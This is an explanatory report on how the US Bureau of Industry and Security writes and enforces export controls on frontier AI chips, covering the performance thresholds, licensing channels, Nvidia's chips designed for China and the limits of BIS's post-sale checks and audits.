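# How governments and chip companies work together on export rules for frontier AI hardware, and where voluntary compliance falls short

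## What rules apply to frontier AI chips, and who checks compliance?

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs very large numbers of multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the computation in training and running an AI model. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, sells accelerators such as the A100, H100 and B300, and AMD sells competing chips. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their time, link thousands of these chips together in data centres.

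The United States restricts exports of frontier AI chips through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules for civilian goods with military uses. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives military reasons for the restrictions: a hostile government could use models trained on American chips to develop weapons, spy on and disrupt computer networks, and spread disinformation. Chips are also easier to control than data or algorithms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons: training needs buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, a seller can refuse to sell a chip to a buyer, and anyone can measure a chip's operations per second.

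BIS's rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), cover exports from the United States, later shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, so a chip stays under American law after it leaves the country. The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to some goods that foreign factories make with American technology. This matters for AI chips because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced accelerators.

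An export licence is BIS's permission for a particular sale, often with conditions. BIS announces in advance how it will treat each class of application. Under a "presumption of denial" it nearly always refuses, while under "case-by-case" review it considers each application without a default answer. The Entity List names organisations that exporters need a licence to supply, and BIS usually refuses those licences.

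Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination, the buyer and the use. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and Group D:5 holds the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The strongest chips already needed a licence for about 40 countries when BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS added these five because it judged that they carry a high risk of diversion, the movement of a controlled item from its permitted destination or user to a forbidden one. A seller also needs a licence to supply a company anywhere in the world if its ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another embargoed country (Covington, 2026), so a Beijing firm's data centre in Frankfurt counts as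 a Chinese buyer.

### How the rules measure a chip

BIS defines the restricted accelerators by arithmetic. Entry 3A090 of its control list, which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints in full, rests on two quantities. The main one is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

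MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (D = A × B + C), in trillions per second. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each of these as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the resulting values. If it has several processing units, their TPPs are added together.

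The other quantity corrects for size:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area includes only logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) with non-planar transistors, the raised kind that modern factories make.

Nvidia's published specifications are enough to work both out. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its die measures 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.04. The H100 performs 989 trillion on a die of 814 square millimetres: a TPP of 15,824 and a density of 19.4. Nvidia also advertises 1,979 trillion for the H100, but that figure assumes sparse matrices, in which the chip can skip many of the zeros, and the EAR count only dense ones. (Half of 1,979 is 989.5, which is why National Law Review arrives at a slightly different 15,832.)

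A chip falls into one of two tiers if it meets either of the tests for that tier:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A separate paragraph, 3A090.c, covers the fast stacked memory beside the processor. Chips below 4,800 TPP fall outside both tiers if their maker neither designs nor markets them for data centres, which exempts most gaming cards. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) describes a licence exception that lets exporters ship some lower-tier chips after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days.

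The A100 exceeds the upper TPP threshold by only 4 per cent, so a version running 4 per cent slower would drop into the lower tier. To fall outside both tiers, a die of the same size would have to stay under 2,400 TPP, less than half the A100's actual TPP. The density test catches smaller dies. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 is in the upper tier if its die is 270 square millimetres or less, which stops a buyer from assembling a powerful system out of many small, fast chips. Designers have responded by building chips that fit just inside these limits. The A100 dates from 2020, and frontier chips are now far more powerful. National Law Review puts the B300 at about 54,000 TPP, more than eleven times the upper threshold.

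### From the designer to the cloud customer

Nvidia, which designs the H100, calculates the chip's TPP and density and decides which entry of the control list applies. The calculation uses Nvidia's own figures, because the EAR define a chip's speed as the highest value the manufacturer claims in its brochures. Designers have a reason not to understate a chip's speed to stay under a threshold, since they would have to understate it to customers too.

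A foundry then makes the silicon (TSMC of Taiwan, for the H100) and a packager joins the die to its memory. Since January 2025, a foundry or packager shipping an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip belongs in the upper tier and is meant for data centres, and it needs a licence on that basis unless it can rebut the presumption. It can do so with TPP and density figures from a designer on BIS's approved list, or from an "authorised" designer, meaning one in Taiwan or certain partner countries that agrees to supply information which the foundry passes on to BIS. It can also use a transistor count, if the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion) and the foundry or an approved packager vouches for the number. An assurance from the final customer is not enough. In November 2026 BIS reduced the number of ways to rebut the presumption for designers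 in places to which advanced chips need a licence.

The packaged chip goes next to a server maker such as Dell, Super Micro or Lenovo. A server takes its control status from the accelerators inside it, so the server maker classifies the machine. For each order, it must also establish where the machine is going, who ultimately owns the buyer and what the buyer will do with it. Some customers buy directly from the designer or the server maker, while others buy through a distributor and then a reseller, which makes sales harder to trace. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, name only three major distributors, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but describe the resellers as a diffuse network of smaller firms worldwide.

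Each firm in that network must make the same licensing decision when it resells the chip. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur that ships an H100 server to Shenzhen without a licence has broken American law even if it has never done business in America. BIS can fine such a firm on its own authority, but an arrest requires an indictment from the Justice Department and, usually, an extradition. Nvidia and the server maker are not liable for what a reseller does unless they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert the goods.

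The data centre operator may use the H100 itself or rent out its computing power over a network, a practice known as remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that renting out computing power fell outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user. Since November 2026, an operator outside the United States has needed a licence to supply companies from Macau or the embargoed countries with more than 12 million TPP in total, roughly 760 H100s. Whoever sells chips to the operator must first look into the operator's customers. The cloud customer does not normally apply for anything, and the others in the chain have to find out who owns it.

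Ordinarily, BIS decides only which designers and packagers go on its approved lists and whether to grant the licences that companies apply for along this route. Companies decide everything else, including whether to apply. If a company wrongly concludes that it needs no licence, it doesn't apply, and licensing officers have nothing to review.

### What a seller has to know

Whether an export is legal often depends on facts about other people, so the EAR tie many duties and penalties to what the seller knew. This knowledge standard doesn't require certainty. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind And Replace* (2025) quotes the legal definition, which includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur. An investigator can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. The standard matters less when the destination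 alone triggers the licence requirement. A firm that sends an H100 to Shanghai without a licence breaks the rules whatever it believed about the buyer. The standard matters most in sales to third countries, where a sale can appear lawful and a violation depends on whether the seller should have seen what would happen next.

In practice, sellers check transactions for red flags, which are signs that oblige them to ask further questions before shipping. The red flags that BIS published for AI chips in May 2025 include a customer that began buying advanced chips only after October 2022, when the first controls arrived, a residential address on an order too large for personal use, an unknown installation site, an address shared with a blacklisted party, and reluctance to name the parent company. None of these proves wrongdoing. Many honest data-centre firms, for example, did not exist before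 2022. But a seller that sees a red flag has to find out more or hold the goods.

BIS's guidance on know-your-customer checks (a seller's inquiries into who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods) forbids a seller to "self-blind", that is, to avoid information it would rather not have. This ban is hard to enforce because an investigator has to show that the seller deliberately avoided a fact, and a question nobody asked leaves little evidence. In November 2026, BIS shifted some of that burden to sellers for sales involving data centres, which made not asking riskier than asking. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre cannot or will not supply enough information about its customers, the seller is presumed to know of the forbidden use until it resolves the doubt.

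### Four levels of checking

The checks that companies undergo fall into four levels, which differ in who does the checking and what happens if a problem is found.

Voluntary measures are those that no rule requires, such as visiting a customer's site when nothing looks suspicious. The government may still press companies to take them. Arnold & Porter read the May 2025 guidance as an attempt to get companies to do stricter voluntary diligence by threatening more enforcement.

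The law requires a company to classify its chips, screen buyers and resolve red flags using its own judgement. The company can face penalties for getting these assessments wrong, but usually nobody outside sees them unless an investigation starts.

BIS can require companies to meet certain conditions in exchange for an export licence. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way in January 2026 for some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. It requires applicants to certify, among other things, that the recipient screens its own remote users and that an American laboratory will test samples of the chips before export. Without this certification, BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial. The weakness of these conditions is that they bind only companies that apply for a licence.

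Independent oversight means checking by a body that the company neither controls nor pays and that can act on what it finds. BIS does this through end-use checks, in which its officials visit a foreign site to see whether the goods are there. The laboratory in the H200 rule nearly meets this definition. It must have no financial interest in any party to the sale, but the applicant names it, and it measures how fast the chips are, not where they end up. Accredited outside auditors would fit better if they could report to BIS, but as Avellar and Grunewald note, no system for accrediting them exists.

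As an H100 moves from Nvidia to a cloud customer, most of the compliance checks are self-assessments that companies are required to make. Ansari argues that export controls assume an ability to verify a chip's use and user after the sale, and to detect diversion through third countries, but do not themselves provide it.

### Rule changes, October 2022 to November 2026

- **7 October 2022:** BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) began to take effect, bringing the first controls on advanced AI chips.
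- **17 November 2023:** BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original chip thresholds with the present two tiers.
- **4 April 2024:** Corrections took effect that split the licence exception for lesser chips in two, as Mondaq reports.
- **5 December 2024:** BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the controls to more foreign-made goods.
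- **15 January 2025:** BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement that it never enforced.
- **16 January 2025:** BIS introduced the presumption for foundries and packagers.
- **13 May 2025:** BIS issued its red flags for AI chips, a day after announcing that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **12 November 2025:** BIS (2025) suspended until 9 November 2026 a rule that extended controls to affiliates of certain listed organisations.
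- **15 January 2026:** BIS moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China and Macau.
- **19 November 2026:** The rule on remote access took effect, with the five new licence countries and the formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out.

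## How does a chip company find out what it may sell?

Nvidia fixes a chip's speed long before the first unit reaches a customer, so it needs to know early whether a design will exceed the export thresholds. Companies can find out in several ways, which differ in how quickly the company gets an answer and how far it can rely on that answer.

| Channel | Who starts it | What BIS receives | Time | Does the answer bind? |
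|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-classification | Company | Nothing in advance | None | BIS gives no answer |
| Classification request | Company | Technical specifications | 14 days | It settles the chip's entry until the rule changes |
| Advisory opinion | Company | Description of a planned sale | 30 days | No |
| NAC notice | Company | The chip's TPP, density and marketing; the buyer | 25 days | Yes, for that buyer and quantity |
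| Licence application | Company | Goods, buyer and intended use | 90 days on paper | Yes, on the licence's conditions |
| "Is informed" letter | BIS | Nothing | Immediate | Yes, on the company that receives it |
| Technical advisory committee | BIS | Advice from industry members | Meetings through the year | No |
| Public comments | BIS | Written comments on a rule | 60 days for the rule of November 2026 | No |

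### Questions, notices and applications

A company usually classifies its own product and ships accordingly, and BIS may not review the reasoning until much later. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) describes investigators using subpoenas and interviews to test a classification after they have opened a case. The performance calculation seldom leaves much room for doubt. Whether a chip was "designed or marketed" for data centres is harder to judge, because the answer depends on the company's intentions and advertising. The distinction matters because an upper-tier data-centre chip needs a licence to go to China, while a gaming card of the same speed may qualify for an exception.

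A company unsure how its product is classified can send BIS the specifications in a classification request, and BIS has 14 days under the EAR to name the correct entry. The reply covers only the item, so to learn whether a particular buyer in Malaysia may have it, the company describes the planned sale in writing and asks for an advisory opinion. BIS has 30 days to answer, and its answer does not commit it to granting a licence later. BIS's old advice that renting out computing power fell outside the EAR took this form, but in November 2026 BIS imposed a licence requirement on large-scale rental to Chinese companies. Companies also have a reason not to ask, because a firm that gets an unwelcome answer and ships anyway can no longer claim that it was unsure.

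For chips close to the limits, BIS created a licence exception based on notification, called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). BIS sets out the terms in *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*. The exception covers lower-tier chips, and upper-tier chips not designed or marketed for data centres, when they are shipped to China, Macau or another embargoed country, or to a company whose ultimate parent is in one of them. At least 25 days before the first shipment, the seller sends BIS the chip's TPP, its density and a data sheet showing how the maker markets it. BIS's *License exceptions* adds that a notice may name only one end user, may not include a distributor and may list at most six items. On the 25th day, BIS's online tracking system shows either a confirmation number, which the seller puts on its export filing, or an instruction to apply for a licence.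 One notice can cover repeated shipments of the same chip to the same user, up to the quantity and value the seller stated.

This resembles a system in which silence means consent, and some exporters read it that way. *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements* (McClafferty and Mince, 2024) reports that BIS corrected this assumption in December 2023, when it told exporters not to expect routine approval at the end of the 25 days. Nvidia told investors in its *2024 Annual Report* (2024) that the NAC procedure had produced no approvals for customers in China, and described BIS's handling of licence requests as "a closed process that does not have clear standards". If a lower-tier chip had no realistic route to a Chinese customer, Nvidia's best option was to design chips below both tiers, where it did not have to notify BIS.

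A company has to apply for a licence to sell chips above the limits. BIS passes the application to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. In December 2025 it sent them the applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China, which they had 30 days to assess, according to Ad Hoc News' *US Government Review of Nvidia’s H200 Chip Exports to China Underway* (2025). If the departments disagree, the dispute goes up through committees of more senior officials and can reach the President. The EAR allow 90 days for a decision or a referral to the President.

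The average licence application took 38 days in 2023 and 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. BIS had lost 101 employees, 19 per cent of its staff, since 2024. Bloomberg, which spoke to more than 20 people familiar with the matter, reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, insisted on examining nearly every application himself and told companies to call him if they wanted one approved. BIS handled nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal year 2023, about 150 per working day. If the volume was still close to that, companies that could reach Kessler by phone may have had an advantage over those that only submitted a complete application.

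### When BIS writes first

BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement applies from that moment. Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022) traced the letter that Nvidia received in August 2022 to section 744.21 of the EAR, which gives BIS this power where it sees an unacceptable risk of military use in China, Russia or four other countries. The law firm added that BIS rarely used such letters. Nvidia has since disclosed that the government informed it directly of further requirements in July 2023, October 2023 and April 2025. The rule of November 2026 gives BIS a similar power over chips bound for data centres that serve Chinese companies, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes.

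Letters are useful to BIS because they are fast, whereas a published rule with a start date gives buyers time to stockpile. But BIS does not publish the letters, so outsiders usually learn of one when the recipient has to tell its investors, and a competitor or reseller may never see the exact terms.

Companies can try to influence a rule before BIS writes it through the agency's technical advisory committees. On these committees, engineers and compliance staff from industry discuss with officials where thresholds should lie and whether foreign firms already sell comparable products. Some sessions are private. BIS needs the expertise because the people who know best how a threshold will affect a chip mostly work for the firms that sell chips, but it can ignore their advice.

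The public has often been able to comment on AI chip rules only after they took effect. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and can be changed after a comment period, in this case 120 days, according to Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration* (2025). On the day of the announcement, Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" in a blog post quoted in Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Four months later, the new administration said it would not enforce the rule, amid what Morrison Foerster describe as protests from industry and American allies. BIS issued the rule on remote access in the same way and is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027.

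### Nvidia's chips for China

Nvidia's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission show how these channels worked for one company over four years. On 26 August 2022, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia, according to the filing reprinted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). The government cited the risk of military use. ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* (2022) reported that about $400 million of Chinese orders for that quarter were at stake. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia could avoid it with a chip that fell short on either measure.

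Nvidia did so with the A800 and then the H800. The A800 had the same TPP as the A100, 4,992, but its links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. BIS had set the threshold at 600 when it published the letter's two tests as a rule in October 2022. The H800 kept the H100's TPP of 15,824, with links at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Thousands of chips share the work of training a large model and must keep passing results to one another, so slow links leave them idle. Engineers can recover some of the lost time by arranging the work so that the chips communicate less. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

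In October 2023, BIS dropped link speed from the test and judged chips only on TPP and density. The A800 exceeded the new TPP threshold of 4,800 by 4 per cent, and the H800 had more than three times the threshold. The rule was to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that it applied immediately to data-centre chips of 4,800 TPP or more, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported. The A800 had been on sale for about a year. By early 2024, Nvidia had not received a licence to ship any of the restricted chips to China. China's share of its data-centre revenue fell from 19 per cent in fiscal year 2023 to a mid-single-digit percentage in the last quarter of fiscal year 2024.

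Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed below both tiers of the new rule. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. It uses the H100's die of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 / 814 = 2.91.

| Test in force from November 2023 | Limit | H20 | Distance below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper tier, by TPP | 4,800 | 2,368 | 51% |
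| Upper tier, by density (TPP of 1,600 or more) | 5.92 | 2.91 | 51% |
| Lower tier, by TPP | 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| Lower tier, by density (TPP of 1,600 or more) | 3.2 | 2.91 | 9% |

The third row shows the limit that constrained the design. At a TPP of 2,400, the chip would have entered the lower tier, and Nvidia would have had to notify BIS under the procedure through which BIS had yet to approve a sale to China. Nvidia therefore gave the chip 85 per cent less computing power than the H100, which put it 32 TPP below the threshold.

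TPP and density measure only arithmetic performance. A chip running a chatbot spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, and the H20 could do this faster than the H100, at about 4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35. On 9 April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. According to Nvidia (2025), the government cited the risk that the chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China". On 14 April, the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely.

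The same week, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that Chinese firms were probably already building such supercomputers with H20s, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Since 2022, BIS had restricted the sale of chips of any speed for Chinese supercomputers. If the think tank was right, some H20s were going to a forbidden use even though the H20 was under every threshold. The think tank called the breaches "likely" and had no authority to inspect the sites.

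Nvidia at first warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. The eventual charge, for surplus stock and supplies it had already agreed to buy, was $4.5 billion, about a tenth of that quarter's revenue. Nvidia (2025) had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the roughly ten weeks of the quarter before the licence requirement arrived, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. The government licensed some H20 sales in August 2025. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), these brought in about $60 million, just over 1 per cent of what the chip had earned in those ten weeks. As of that report, published in February 2026, Nvidia had earned nothing under a later licence for small amounts of the more powerful H200.

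### Obeying the line or defeating its purpose

A company can use a published threshold to design a chip that falls outside the restrictions, which it may then sell unless the buyer or the use is forbidden. By its own account, Nvidia did this. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Trying to Best Serve Chinese Market Despite US Export Controls* (2025) quotes Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, as saying in May 2025, "Our job is to comply with the export controls". He added that the government also expected the company to do its best within those controls, and that Nvidia would obey a complete ban if the government wanted one. Nvidia rejects as "incorrect" the allegation that it satisfies the letter of the rules but not their "spirit", and it puts the word "loopholes" in quotation marks.

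The record gives this account some support. BIS has brought no case against Nvidia over the A800, the H800 or the H20, and each time it changed the requirement instead. When BIS chose the 2,400 threshold in 2023, it had already seen the A800, so it knew that Nvidia would design chips up to whatever limit it set. It could have set a lower threshold, or made companies give notice of any data-centre chip that came near the limit.

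BIS restricted these chips to keep them out of Chinese military systems and supercomputers. Critics argue that a chip can pass every test and still frustrate that aim if it is excellent at an AI task the formula fails to measure. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, told a defence forum that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit in a way that still enabled China to do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government restricted Nvidia's H20 16 months later. By then Nvidia had sold billions of dollars' worth, and the government had to learn what the chip was good for by watching customers buy it.

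The critics are right about the effect. Nvidia knows more than BIS about which properties of a chip matter for AI, and it used that knowledge to choose which ones to cut. Whether Nvidia had a duty to do otherwise is a harder question, and later events make such a duty difficult to define. In January 2026, BIS opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Covington. The H200, which falls within both limits, has a TPP of 15,824, nearly seven times that of the H20. The H200 still needs a licence, with conditions, which the H20 at first did not. But a company that had held back the H20 to respect the 2023 policy would have been observing a limit that the government itself greatly relaxed two years later. The purpose of a rule can reasonably guide a regulator drafting the next one, but it is much less useful to an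 engineer designing a chip.

Designing to the American limit also caused Nvidia trouble in China. In September 2025, China's antitrust regulator published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products, breaching the terms on which China had approved its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Nvidia replied that American export controls required it to do so. It also concluded that it could no longer create a competitive data-centre chip for China that both governments would approve.

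### One licence requirement, two readings

A threshold at least gives BIS and exporters the same number to refer to. In May 2026, it emerged that BIS and some exporters disagreed about whether the licence requirement for sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, such as a Beijing firm's data centre in Malaysia, was being enforced.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains how the confusion arose. BIS introduced the requirement in November 2023, in section 744.23 of the EAR. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved it, for upper-tier chips, into section 742.6 as part of a new worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements.

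An exporter who looked up the rule after that would find the old requirement inside a worldwide one that BIS had said it would not enforce. The exporter could conclude that the Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing firm needed a licence no more than any other Malaysian buyer did. But BIS interprets its promise as covering only requirements that were new in 2025. The licence requirement for subsidiaries of Chinese firms dated from 2023, so the promise did not cover it.

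There was evidence for BIS's reading before the guidance appeared. The January 2026 rule, as printed in the Federal Register, kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, which would have been pointless if those companies needed no licence. Covington also told clients that month that the requirement was still in force, but it cited section 744.23 as the source. According to BIS, the AI Diffusion Rule had removed the requirement from that section for the strongest chips.

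Questions from exporters who were still unsure prompted BIS to issue the guidance on 31 May 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Tolomia's *The U.S. is closing a loophole that let Chinese firms buy Nvidia* (2026) quotes a bureau spokesperson as saying that BIS was "clarifying export license requirements that have been in place since 2023". Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, blamed BIS's own decision not to enforce some of its controls, in a post that Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) reproduces.

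It is uncertain how many chips reached Chinese subsidiaries in the intervening year. One person in the chip supply chain told Reuters it was hundreds of thousands, but the source is anonymous and BIS has published no count. An Nvidia official said the guidance changed nothing for the company because the Commerce Department had already told it of the requirement in a letter, as Tolomia also reports. If so, the largest seller had a clear answer while other firms in the supply chain were still relying on the public text, though BIS could have told them all at the same time by publishing one page.

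The guidance left the sales in place, and BIS allowed legitimate data centres to keep using their chips until further notice. BIS referred exporters that might have shipped without a licence to voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own possible violation and may receive a smaller penalty.

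## What can governments check after a chip is sold?

Voluntary self-disclosure covers only the violations that companies notice and choose to report. To find others, BIS can read export filings, demand company records and send officials to foreign sites. It can also put buyers on public lists and refer cases to prosecutors.

### From the export filing to the site visit

Before a chip leaves the United States, the exporter, or the freight company acting for it, enters the goods, the parties and the destination in a federal database called the Automated Export System, which returns a number as proof of filing. BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officers can search these filings, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, but the public cannot. The database covers only goods leaving the United States, so a server built in Taiwan and shipped straight to Malaysia does not appear in it, even though the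 EAR govern the sale.

BIS can also demand a company's own documents and compare the licence and the buyer's end-use statement with the invoice, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving log, to see whether the goods moved as the exporter declared. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of these checks as low, because a smuggler can forge documents or hide behind obscure companies. They could not establish how systematically BIS makes the checks.

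The record-keeping rules also do not generally require inventory logs. BIS may be able to work out that a data centre received 2,000 chips over three years but have no document showing how many are still there. The exceptions are "Data Center Validated End Users", operators that BIS approves in advance to receive chips without a licence for each shipment. They must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

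To find out whether the chips are still there, someone has to go and look. BIS calls a visit before it grants a licence a pre-license check, and a visit after delivery a post-shipment verification. Both are end-use checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) sets out the five steps:

1. A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments and proposes which ones to check.
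2. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer arranges the visit with the American embassy.
3. The officer goes to the site, looks for the goods, asks how the company uses them and collects evidence.
4. The specialist records the result and recommends a rating, which a supervisor approves or changes.
5. If the result is bad, the specialist puts the company on an internal watch list and may open an investigative lead or nominate the company for a public list.

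A "favorable" rating means the buyer is using the goods as the rules allow. "Unfavorable" means the officer found signs of a violation, such as diversion. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because nobody answered or the officer could not find the goods.

Inspectors can be deceived even when they complete a visit. In March 2026, prosecutors brought a case against three men linked to Super Micro, alleging that the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already sent to China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to confirm that the equipment runs and to check the labels for tampering.

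### How many checks BIS can make

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year ending September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Of these, 54 took place before shipment and 1,786 after. Export control officers, the BIS staff posted at embassies and consulates, made about 88 per cent of them. There were 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). That is roughly 135 checks each over the year, or more than one every two working days.

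BIS does not report how many of these checks concerned AI chips. The officers cover everything under the EAR, and the convictions BIS lists for the year include cases about guns for Mexico and aircraft parts for Venezuela. Outsiders also cannot work out what share of exported chips BIS checks, because the filings that would give the total are confidential.

The closest public figures cover all goods, not only chips. A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), reports that American companies made 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024. BIS selected 174 of them, about one in 10,000, for a post-shipment verification. The ratio makes coverage look worse than it is, because most of those exports were presumably harmless and BIS tries to pick the risky ones. But a single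 missed shipment of AI servers can be worth millions of dollars.

Large numbers of AI chips end up in a few big buildings, where inspectors can find them much more easily than in a reseller's warehouse. Malaysia has 55 data centres in operation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). Visiting each of them annually would take about 3 per cent of the number of checks BIS made in 2025. Yearly visits to the large sites in South-East Asia therefore look feasible, provided that BIS knows which sites hold controlled chips and the host governments agree.

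BIS has asked Congress for far more money to do this work:

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $86 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 | 299 | 669 |

The 2024 figures come from BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025), and the totals for the two later years come from Torres (2026), *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Kessler (2026) gave the later enforcement figures in his testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, *FY27 BIS Budget*, and called the bureau's enforcement resources "spread too thin". The FY2027 request would raise the number of enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65. Fewer officers may be making checks than there are posts. Lokmat Times reported that Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove told a House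 hearing that BIS had been operating with "only 11" officers making them.

Congress decides the final budget and has cut such requests before. For fiscal 2026, the administration asked for $303 million, $68 million more than Congress provided. BIS justified the request by citing its agents' workload, which averaged 26 cases and 19 leads each.

BIS may be short of more than money. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. But BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last tried to make a bureau-wide one in 2016.

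### What the auditors found in BIS's files

The Commerce Department's inspector general published both audits in 2026. The first, in May, examined checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 meant to catch goods on their way to Russia and Belarus. It didn't cover AI chips, but BIS uses the same process for them.

The specialists who choose what to check were searching millions of shipping records by hand, using spreadsheets. One looked back 12 months and another five years. Most of those interviewed did not know or use the bureau's own guide to choosing targets. Of the 157 checks the auditors reviewed, 111 lacked supporting records in the case system, and for seven of these the specialists could not find even the report of the visit. Supervisors often had only the officer's summary when they approved a "favorable" rating. The inspector general had reported several of the same weaknesses in 2020.

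The June audit covered all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong over five fiscal years. Of these, 99 were still open, and in 23 of the open cases nobody had made the visit. The goods in those 23 cases totaled only $1.75 million, so the missed checks matter less than the reason for them, which is that the software could not alert supervisors to overdue checks. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors.

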